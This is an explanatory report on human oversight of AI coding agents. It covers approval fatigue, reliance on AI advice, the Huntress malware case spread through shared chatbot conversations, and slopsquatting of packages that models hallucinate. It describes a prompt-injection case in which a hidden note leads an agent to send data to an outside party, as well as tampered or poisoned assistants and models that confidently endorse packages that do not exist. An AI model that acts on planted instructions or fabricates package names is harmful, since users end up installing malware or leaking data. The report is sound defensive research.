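Bad requests were common in both experiments, so participants soon had a reason to look for them. A developer at work may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one appears, which makes Anthropic's single swapped prompt the more realistic test in this respect. The tasks also differed. Yan counted it as overreach when the assistant phoned the airport to confirm a flight, but most participants allowed it. The rarity of harmful requests probably explains some of the gap between these results and Anthropic's, but it can't explain all of it.

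### Fatigue and habit

Surveys suggest that working developers have habits like the testers'. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading files that contain secrets or running destructive commands. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was still 61%. A developer can read every line her agent writes and still approve, without checking, a command that installs a package whose code never appears in her diff.

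Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve casually may run into more problems, so this doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness. The participants came from LinkedIn and a paid survey panel and described their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

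Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read the requests called it "exhausting". Another said the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In a smaller study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used AI agents chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompt.

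Approving agents' actions without proper review has sometimes caused damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, and software companies encountered it long before coding agents. Windows Vista, which Microsoft released in 2007, interrupted users with a prompt before any program made a change to the system. In *User Account Control*, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for that part of Windows, reported that people running their own computers approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after an update. He worried that they were answering "out of habit". The approval rate has the same weakness as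 Anthropic's, but Microsoft had better evidence from a laboratory study. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one at all.

Microsoft decided to show fewer prompts and make them clearer. With its new designs, 83% of participants could explain why the prompt had appeared. The old prompts had also helped even when nobody read them, because software makers rewrote their programs to avoid triggering them. The number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. There is less room for this kind of improvement with coding agents, because an agent composes new commands for each job and has no customers to keep.

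### Where human attention is best spent

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the "no" option for a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change. Many of the plan rejections are therefore probably requests for revision, unrelated to safety. They still show that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

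A plan is easier to judge than a command. The user sees it once, in ordinary language, while she is still thinking about the task, and she knows better than anyone else whether it matches what she wanted. Users' other interventions follow the same pattern. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products instead show one raw line of command text, which gives the user less information to judge by than any other kind of prompt.

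More informative prompts help people refuse unsafe requests, but they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues showed one group the user's original instructions and the history of the task, organized around the likely consequences of the pending action. In one scenario, the user had said that an outside auditor should receive only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asked to send that file to the auditor. The request looked normal because the auditor was an approved recipient. With the fuller display, people approved 24% of unsafe requests, compared with 55% with the conventional prompt. They also took about 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. At a hundred prompts a day, that would take 55 minutes instead of 27. Few developers would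 accept that, so informative prompts are practical only if there are far fewer of them.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't easily reduce the number of prompts. Yan had one group write standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about, whereas people who had written no rules and judged every action approved 40%. Yan did not randomly assign some of the rule-writers to their group, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

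Experienced users save attention by approving fewer actions one by one. Instead, they watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Resilient Cyber summarises an Anthropic study in which newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%. This approach works when the agent designs a feature badly, because the developer can discard it, but it works poorly when the agent installs a malicious package, because the install script may have copied the developer's passwords before she notices anything.

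The evidence favours asking people about the plan and the few actions they can't undo, and leaving routine commands to a sandbox or an automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People may miss problems in a plan too. Anthropic's experiment swapped a command, not a step in a plan, so it doesn't show how many testers would have noticed a dangerous step among twenty sensible ones. Approving a plan in Claude Code can also start auto mode, after which the user sees few further requests. If the plan for the sports club's invoices names the PDF package, the developer can question the choice before anything runs, but she may have little to judge it by except the agent's recommendation.

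## Why people act on what an AI recommends

The argument's third premise is that users treat what a model or a marketplace offers as safe. To test it, we have to separate what people think of an AI from what they do with its advice. The developer at the sports club may accept the agent's choice of PDF package because she admires the agent, or because she is in a hurry, even though she thinks it careless. She ends up with the same package either way, but the premise fits the first case much better than the second.

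### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain of the outcome and has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation without checking it, whether or not the person says she trusts it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on tools they distrust, because checking takes time or because they don't know how to do it.

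Relying on a source is often sensible. It is warranted when the source is usually right about the kind of question being asked, the person has good evidence of this, and checking would take more effort than it is worth. If any of these conditions fails, reliance is unwarranted, even if the advice happens to be right.

As a rough rule, reading a package's code before installing it is worthwhile if it saves more, on average, than the developer's time costs. The average saving is the chance that the package is malicious, multiplied by the cost of an infection and by the share of malicious packages that reading would catch. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the packages an agent picks is malicious, that an infection costs £100,000, and that ten minutes of reading would catch half of the malicious ones. Reading then saves £5 on average, which is less than ten minutes of a developer's pay, so she would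 be right to skip it. If the program handles payments and an infection would cost £10 million, reading saves £500 and she should do it. A hurried developer may also leave out losses that fall on other people. Reading is never worthwhile for somebody who can't read code, because they would catch nothing.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates instead of checking other available information, makes unwarranted reliance more likely. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. A developer makes the first kind of mistake when she assumes a change is harmless because the agent's summary mentions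 no risk.

Trust transfer means treating an item as safe because a trusted platform, author or tool presents it. It can happen without automation. Someone who installs a plugin because it appears in a well-known company's marketplace may be transferring their trust in the company to the stranger who uploaded the plugin.

### Testing "safe by default"

Users differ in how much they assume that AI output is "safe by default", a phrase people often use to describe the danger.

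A developer might tell all his colleagues that AI models make things up, yet still run a command that a model suggests for repairing a program that won't start. He runs it because it looks plausible and checking it would take longer than he wants to spend, even though he doesn't believe it is safe. Warning him about AI errors won't help, since he already agrees with the warning, but a sandbox or a quicker way to check the command might.

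An experienced developer may check only the packages she hasn't heard of. She can mostly rely on the others, because many people use well-known packages and a few of them examine the code. This doesn't protect her when someone adds malicious code to a familiar package, as happened with xz. In Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era*, Tanya Janca, who teaches secure programming, recommends using only releases that are at least seven days old, because people usually catch malicious ones within a week. Waiting lets a developer benefit from other people's checks, though a week wouldn't have protected anyone from xz, whose backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks. The experienced developer also has to notice that a package is unfamiliar, which is harder when an agent adds packages that nobody asked for.

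The sports club's treasurer can't check the code. He may believe the invoice page is safe, or he may never have thought about it. He can still judge how much harm a mistake would do. He could reasonably rely on an agent for a page announcing the summer party, but a programmer should review a page that holds members' names, addresses and payments.

The sceptic, the experienced developer and the treasurer all act without a check that could reveal the harm, but they need not all believe that AI output is safe. The premise would be more accurate if it said that people rely on what a model offers, whether or not they trust it. Surveys that measure only trust can't show whether this is true.

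### More use, less trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs a large yearly survey of developers. Its report *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), though *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) cites 33% from the same 2025 survey. Even if the higher figure is right, at least about 46% of developers used AI tools in 2025 without saying they trusted the tools' accuracy, since 79% used them and only 33% expressed trust.

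Use of AI tools can grow even as trust in them falls. A programmer can benefit from a tool that is often wrong if she can spot its mistakes quickly and they do little harm. People who started using AI in 2025 had also waited longer than other users, so they were probably more sceptical, and their answers could lower average trust among users even if nobody changed their mind. Others may have trusted the tools less because they used them more and saw more of their errors. In that case, falling trust would reflect better judgement, and the concern would be whether people act on it.

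The survey's respondents are also not a random sample of developers. Our World in Data points out that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Changes from one year to the next may therefore partly reflect who chose to answer. The decline may also have stopped. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses, and Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) describes confidence as growing in some areas.

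In January 2026, Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). A careful developer wouldn't fully trust a colleague's code either, so the 96% is less alarming than it sounds. The 48% is more useful because it describes behaviour, and it implies that about half of these developers sometimes commit code they haven't checked. Sonar benefits from publicising the gap between distrust and checking, but its figure for checking is close to what academic researchers found among professionals a few weeks later.

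### What experience changes

Fawzy and colleagues compared people with different amounts of programming experience. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 665 people they screened, 386 said they vibe coded. They invited 260 of these and received 181 responses in February 2026. They discarded 13 incomplete responses and 6 finished implausibly fast, which left 162 participants: 54 with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals.

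About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", also at about 45%. People with no programming background reported checking less often, and only in that group did anyone say "never".

Their opinions of the code differed much less. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's median answer.

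| Statement, in short | No programming background | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I trust AI code that I don't fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| I usually run it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| When there is an error, I ask the AI again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
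| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The differences between groups were statistically significant only in the last two rows. Fawzy and colleagues call the pattern a possible "perception–action gap", in which people at every experience level know AI code can be bad, but the less experienced are less able to do anything about it.

The contrast between opinion and behaviour is real but modest. Most statements about checking showed no significant difference either, and the differences that appeared were fairly small. The researchers designed the survey to detect medium-sized differences, so it could have missed smaller ones in people's opinions. Its questions about quality were also so general that a treasurer and a security engineer could both agree that AI code "hides deeper problems" even if only the engineer could name one.

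The row about careful testing or review is the hardest to interpret. All three groups mostly agreed with the statement, but the people with no programming background also said they checked code less often. They may have taken "test or review" to mean trying the program out, while professionals who gave the same answer may have read the code. Because the statement combines the two activities, equal scores don't show that the groups are equally protected.

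Practice seems to matter more than job title. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had vibe coded, how many hours a week they did it and how many hours they programmed without it, the group a person belonged to no longer predicted how often they checked the code, but hours spent programming without vibe coding did. Each step up the scale of those hours was associated with about 15% higher odds of reporting more frequent checking. Writing code by hand may maintain the skill needed to check it, or careful people may prefer to write more of it themselves. We can't determine which from a survey taken at one point in time. If the first explanation is right, a professional who hands all her programming to agents will gradually become worse at checking their work. Among people with no programming background, 46% never programmed without vibe coding.

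These are self-reports, and the groups are also a little uncertain. Of the 96 participants the researchers could match to their screening answers from four weeks earlier, a quarter had changed category. Only one had switched between non-developer and professional, so the comparison between those two groups is the most dependable.

Fawzy and colleagues also asked what would make AI-generated code easier and safer to use or trust, and all 162 participants answered. The most common request was for reliable code, with warnings about errors and suggested fixes. Others wanted to follow the work step by step, or to have clearer explanations of what the code did and why the AI had written it that way. Requests about safety, privacy and risk were the least common. The three groups wanted broadly the same things.

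An AI's explanations can make people rely on it more without improving their judgement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people working with an AI more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct. It is still reasonable to ask for an explanation, especially for people who can't read code. But a warning from a separate program would help more than a reassuring explanation from the model that wrote the code, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the explanation.

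### Experiments with insecure assistants

Experiments avoid the main weakness of these surveys, because researchers can inspect the code that people produce. The best-known experiments used assistants that are now very old. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. One group could use an assistant based on an OpenAI model of the time, and the other worked without it. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code but was more likely to believe it was secure. Within that group, people who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

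*Lost at C* (2023) found a much smaller effect. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 computing students write a shopping-list program in C, where security mistakes are easy to make. Students with an AI assistant introduced critical security bugs at most 10% more often than students without one. The tasks and participants differed from Perry's, so an assistant's effect on security probably depends heavily on what people use it for.

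The assistants in both experiments made ordinary mistakes, but *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberate tampering. Thirty professional developers completed three programming tasks in a laboratory. Those who used a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code were more likely to include such code than those who used a code-completion tool or no AI. A chat assistant supplies a whole solution at once, which may leave the developer with fewer decisions to think about. However, the exact rates mean little because the experiment split only 30 people into several groups.

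Models have improved so much that the amount of insecure code in these studies is almost no guide to the assistants of late 2026. Their findings about people are more likely to last, in particular that developers can feel more secure while writing less secure code. In Anthropic's swapped-command experiment, a newer and much larger test of a tampered assistant, most testers approved the dangerous command, so unwarranted reliance hasn't disappeared with better models. The experiment involved commands instead of code, though. It also had no group working without an agent, so it can't show whether AI made people less careful than they would have been with, say, a command from a website.

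The evidence on whether distrust protects people is mixed. The more sceptical participants in Perry's study wrote safer code, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of problems with agents were less careful than those who did not. Neither result shows that changing people's attitudes would change their behaviour. Perry's sceptical participants, for example, may already have been better programmers.

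### A malicious answer on a trusted website

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an alert about a Mac infected with Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the infection had started with a Google search for how to clear disk space, not with the deceptive email or fake installer its investigators had expected.

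Two links near the top of the search results led to conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Both were real pages on the chatbots' own websites. An attacker had created the conversations, made them public with the sharing feature and pushed them up the search results. They looked like ordinary help, with numbered steps and assurances that the procedure was safe. The victim read the ChatGPT conversation and pasted the recommended command into Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands.

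The command downloaded the malware, which prompted the victim for their system password and used it to take full control of the computer. It could then collect passwords saved in browsers and replace two cryptocurrency wallet apps with fakes. Huntress found similar results for several other searches about freeing up space on a Mac.

Huntress lists five kinds of trust that the attacker exploited. Each had some basis, but none was evidence that the command was safe.

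| What the victim trusted | What it was evidence of |
|---|---|
| A high place in the search results | Google's system ranked the page as relevant |
| The ChatGPT website | OpenAI hosted the page |
| The familiar look of a conversation | The page came from a chatbot |
| Plausible instructions | Mac maintenance sometimes involves Terminal |
| The habit of pasting commands | Earlier commands had worked |

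This is a clear case of trust transfer. The victim was reading a stranger's conversation with ChatGPT and hadn't asked it anything. The reliability of ChatGPT's answers to its own users had no bearing on whether that stranger was honest. The case shows that a chatbot's reputation can make a stranger's page more convincing, but not that a person who asks a chatbot how to free up space will receive malware.

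Huntress argues that victims weren't careless, because they had "no red flags" to notice. This is true of the computer's own warnings, since Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded apps, doesn't inspect commands pasted into Terminal. But the attack did include one warning sign, a request for the system password that didn't look like a normal macOS dialog. Huntress itself advises people to be suspicious when a tool they don't fully understand asks for a password. Somebody who rarely uses Terminal may not know what a proper request looks like, so the sign would mostly have helped experienced users, who needed it least.

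Reading the instructions carefully didn't protect the victim, because the command hid its download address by encoding it. It would have been more useful to ask who had written the page. Shared chatbot conversations are user content, like forum posts, even though they appear under the company's name.

### OWASP's warning

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications. According to Talk Python To Me's *OWASP Top 10 (2025 List) for Python Devs* (2026), the latest edition came out on 31 December 2025 with three additional topics outside the ten. One is titled "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code ('Vibe Coding')".

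Janca argued for including vibe coding even though the team had no data showing that AI-generated code was causing significantly more risk than code written by people, she says in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, which calls her the list's lead author. She says they added the entry because of community feedback, their professional experience and what others were sharing online. She told Stack Overflow's podcast that her colleagues had objected that "literally zero data" in their collection supported it. She persuaded them by proposing to admit this in the document and to leave vibe coding out of the top ten.

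OWASP's data could hardly have supported the entry even if vibe coding were very dangerous. The data covers nearly three million applications and comes mostly from companies that test software or sell scanners. It records the kind of weakness they found, but not whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code. Janca wants companies to share their investigations of real attacks, which could show where each mistake came from, but few companies write such reports and fewer would publish them. Without that information, the data can't support the claim that AI code is riskier than code written by people, or the claim that it is as safe.

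Janca advises developers to read and fully understand AI-generated code before committing it. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* likewise says that every AI-generated change should have a human owner, whose approval should mean that the owner has reviewed and understood it. Following this advice would restore human review as defined earlier.

Few people could follow the advice for everything an agent writes. At SmartBear's recommended limit of 300 lines an hour, a developer could read about 2,400 lines in an eight-hour day, and an agent can produce that much in a morning. Janca herself once used an AI to translate 80 programming examples into another language for a training course and ran out of time to review them all. She discovered in front of the client, at about the 64th example, that the AI had removed her error handling and made the program show internal error details to users.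 She could recognise the mistake as soon as she read the code, but the treasurer could not have.

A more realistic rule would ask people to read in full only the code where a mistake does the most harm, such as logins, payments and the scripts that run during installation. The cheat sheet already recommends extra care with some of these. People who can't read code would still need to find somebody who can, or avoid building anything that could seriously hurt others.

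The cheat sheet's advice on packages is easier to follow. It warns developers not to assume that a package is safe, or even that it exists, just because an AI suggested it. Before installing one, they should look it up in the registry and check how old it is, how many people download it and who maintains it. A package deserves suspicion if it is less than 30 days old or if its only maintainer has published nothing else. These checks take a minute or two and don't require reading code, so the treasurer could do them too, as long as the agent told him the package's name before installing it.

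## Packages that AI models name but that do not exist

According to the cheat sheet, AI models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. Researchers call these hallucinated packages. The mistake is usually harmless because the package manager finds nothing under the name and the installation fails. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the same command downloads the attacker's code. Registering hallucinated names for this purpose is called slopsquatting.

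### Why models produce these names

A language model writes by predicting text one fragment at a time. Unless it has a tool for searching a registry, it doesn't check whether a package exists. Package names follow patterns that are easy to imitate. Many combine a purpose with a file format, or begin with the name of the larger product they extend. A model that has learned these patterns can produce a name that fits them but belongs to no package. *Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, describes models joining fragments such as "wave" and "socket" when a task called for new or obscure technology.

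Other errors start from real names. In Python, the name a programmer writes in her code can differ from the one she installs. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Protocol Buffers, which Python code refers to as "google.protobuf". A model may tell the user to install "google-protobuf", which was not on the paper's list of PyPI packages. Models also confuse programming languages. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) found that 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented belonged to real JavaScript packages. Deleted packages accounted for almost none of the errors.

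Slopsquatting resembles typosquatting, the Browserify attacker's method of registering a name close to a popular package's. A slopsquatter instead asks models programming questions and registers the names of packages in the answers that don't exist. The victim can copy the name exactly and still install malware. Looking for misspellings helps little. In Spracklen's study, only 13.4% of the invented names were within two characters of a real package's name, and nearly half differed from every real name by six or more.

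Seth Larson, who works on Python's security, suggested the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). He had been discussing registry logs of requests for missing packages. These logs show which names people have tried to install, so they could help a registry block those names or an attacker choose among them.

### From the question to the installed code

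*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) divides the attack into six steps. The table lists them and adds who could stop the attack at each one.

| Step | When a developer works by hand | When an agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker collects names that models invent | Nobody | Nobody |
| The attacker publishes malware under one of them | The registry, but neither npm nor PyPI reviews new packages | The same |
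| A user asks a model for code | She can ask for a package she already knows | The user may not know any |
| The model's answer includes the attacker's name | She can look the package up | Nobody reads the name |
| The package manager installs the package | She can decide not to run the command | The agent runs it |
| The malicious code runs | Too late | Too late |

On the six-level scale of Jha and colleagues, an agent can install packages without the developer from the fourth level up.

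*The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) argues that a colleague who reviews the finished work is unlikely to catch the malicious package. The reviewer sees perhaps 400 lines of new code that pass their tests and one extra line in the manifest, and the malware has already run by the time the review starts.

In these cases, losing human choice of the package may matter more than losing human review. A developer who types a package's name normally has a reason to want that package, such as a colleague's recommendation. When a model produces the name, perhaps nobody has ever had a reason to want it.

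People can also notice that something is wrong when an installation fails. Park asked an OpenAI agent for a small web application, which crashed when he ran it. The agent told him to install a missing package, but the installation failed because no such package existed. If an attacker had registered that name, the installation would have succeeded and Park would have had less reason to be suspicious.

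### The 2024 models

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models with questions from Stack Overflow and with tasks that another model had written from descriptions of real packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers checked the recommended packages against lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

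An attacker needs invented names that come up again, so the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same name appeared in all ten answers for 43% of the packages and never reappeared for 39%. Of all the invented names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models.

Some studies from this period probably overstated the problem. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that many Python modules come with the language and so don't appear on PyPI. Counting these modules as invented packages raised the hallucination rate in their tests by as much as 9.4 percentage points. They did not recalculate Spracklen's figures, so it isn't clear how much those would fall.

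### Churilov's replication

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the models' package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one such mention.

| Model | Invented, % of package mentions | In Python | In JavaScript | Answers with an invented package, % |
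|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of nonexistent packages when counted by mentions and the lowest when counted by answers, mainly because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

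By this measure, commercial models barely improved in two years, even though they became much better at programming. The best of the 2024 models, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the new group, had caught up with the commercial ones. However, the two studies collected package names somewhat differently, so a difference of a percentage point between them means little. Churilov took the names from install commands and from import statements in the code, while Spracklen's team mostly asked each model to list the packages required.

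The five models are also older or smaller than the best ones of late 2026, and they answered without searching the web or trying to install anything. An agent that does either would discover many of its mistakes. Park found that coding agents in 2025 invented roughly half as many packages as models answering alone. But he ran only ten tasks with agents, and an AI had written those tasks, some of which called for libraries that did not exist. Small models that people run on their own computers remain much worse. Djire and colleagues tested eight, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found rates from 16.1% to 47.9%.

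All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. He suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name instead of the one needed to install it. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of models from four AI companies.

Attackers can't register some of the invented names. An npm name can begin with a prefix, called a scope, that belongs to one publisher. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the nonexistent package "@dbml/sql-to-dbml", which only the project that owns "@dbml" could publish. Four of the 104 shared names have this protection. PyPI also refuses some names, though Churilov doesn't know how many names on the current list it would accept.

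### How live checks corrected the counts

Churilov had published higher figures in earlier versions of the study. He had compared the models' answers with lists of packages from 2025, so he counted packages as invented if they were published after the list was made but before the model recommended them. In November 2026 he checked the names against the registries. He used two lookup methods for each registry, repeated the check at least 12 hours later, and counted a name as missing only if every lookup agreed. If a package existed, he compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer to separate real recommendations from invented names that somebody had registered afterwards.

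The larger correction concerned the names that Python code uses for packages. Code that uses the package opencv-python refers to it as "cv2", so a model that writes "cv2" in its code is correct. The earlier versions had counted such names as invented packages. Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were correct references of this kind, 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept.

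Rates fell by about a fifth for every model. His stored data contained 139 names shared by all five models, although he had reported 127. The corrections removed 35 of the 139, including 26 that were correct references in code. Some errors of this kind probably remain, because the list he used to recognise them covers only about 1,157 common names.

### Whether anyone registers the names

Somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 different names the models had invented, roughly 1%, within about six months. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of these packages. One of the other three had carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Companies and researchers sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them, so registration alone doesn't prove hostile intent.

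An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. On 29 April 2026, he sent the shared names privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day, he put the list in a public repository by mistake, and it stayed there until 7 November. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. A stricter comparison of names with similar length and frequency also found no detectable effect.

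This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. The stricter comparison included only 87 of the published names and could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list also attracted little attention, with 20 downloads of the archived copy and one public copy of the repository.

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested once hosted malware. npm has replaced the malware under 13 of these names with its own placeholders, and the ten malicious packages on PyPI are gone. Attackers may have chosen the names to imitate real packages, rather than because a model suggested them. But a developer who followed one of these suggestions while the malware was available would have installed it.

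*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, July 2026) reports that researchers used invented names to run code through popular AI assistants. Confirmed criminal cases are harder to find. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes attackers who published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, under names that a model might plausibly invent. This doesn't show that a model ever suggested those names. The malware ran when a program loaded the package, so npm's block on install scripts would not have stopped it.

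### A rough estimate of the risk

For a simple estimate from Churilov's figures, suppose the answers a company's developers receive mention packages 1,000 times. If 4% of those mentions are of packages that don't exist, there are 40 of them. If somebody later registers the names used in 1% of those 40, an average of 0.4 mentions, or one in every 2,500 overall, lead to something the developers can install.

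The chance of malware is lower, but nobody knows by how much. If only one of the 25 registered packages was hostile, the one known to have carried malware, then about one mention in 62,500 leads to malware. If the 22 uninspected packages were all hostile too, the figure is about one in 2,700. The one in 10,000 used in the earlier example about whether reading a package is worth the time lies between the two.

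The calculation wrongly treats every invented name as equally common. The 104 shared names were less than 5% of the distinct invented names but accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker would look for names like these. Each appeared about 26 times on average, so registering one would add roughly 0.16 installable mentions per 1,000 to the estimate of 0.4. Finding such names is cheap, since Churilov's tests cost about $1,160, and publishing a package is free.

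Other simplifications make the estimate too high. People don't install every package a model names. The 1% built up over six months, so someone who followed a suggestion in the first week faced a smaller risk. The prompts may also differ from what developers ask. The models Churilov tested named nonexistent packages about twice as often for tasks a model had written as for questions from Stack Overflow.

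### When the user supplies the name

A user can also ask a model about a package that doesn't exist, perhaps because another chatbot recommended it or because it appeared in shared instructions, as happened with an invented package called react-codeshift. Dasu, Kundu and Tan's *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026) reports how 17 open-weight models responded to 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, some of which named a nonexistent package.

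The models wrote code for nonexistent npm packages 94% of the time and for nonexistent PyPI packages 63% of the time. They usually corrected misspelled names of real packages, with an error rate of only 14%. Models with at least 80 billion parameters were not much safer and still complied with 85% of requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages.

DeepSeek V3.2 gave an install command, usage examples, a list of options and a security tip when asked how to load a program's settings with a nonexistent npm package. MiniMax-M3, the most reliable model in the study overall, was asked about a nonexistent package for cleaning up text that users submit to a website, and said it came from Microsoft. Detailed answers like these give developers less reason to look the package up.

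These percentages measure how often models accept a false package name given in the request, not how often they invent one. In Churilov's study, fewer than 5% of DeepSeek V3.2's package mentions were invented, but here it accepted every nonexistent npm and Rust package it was asked about. The npm result comes from only twelve requests, and the tests did not include the leading commercial models or let any model search a registry.

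Asking a model how to use a package is therefore a poor way to check that it exists. Asking directly whether it exists works better. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four of the older models whether a package was valid, three answered correctly more than 75% of the time. That accuracy is still too low to rely on, and checking the registry is just as quick.

### Why a registry lookup is not enough

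Many tools and guides recommend checking that a package exists before installing it. This check catches names that nobody has registered, so it mainly spares developers a failed installation. It does not catch names that an attacker has already registered. It has some security value if it keeps an unregistered name out of a manifest, since an attacker could register that name later.

A package that an AI model names can exist and still be the wrong one. For *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a research paper had listed as invented by AI models, and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The tool that does this is called tabula-py, while "tabula" formats text as tables and had its last release in 2012. Nothing suggests that "tabula" is malicious, but a developer who installed it for PDF extraction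 would be running a stranger's code without getting the tool they needed.

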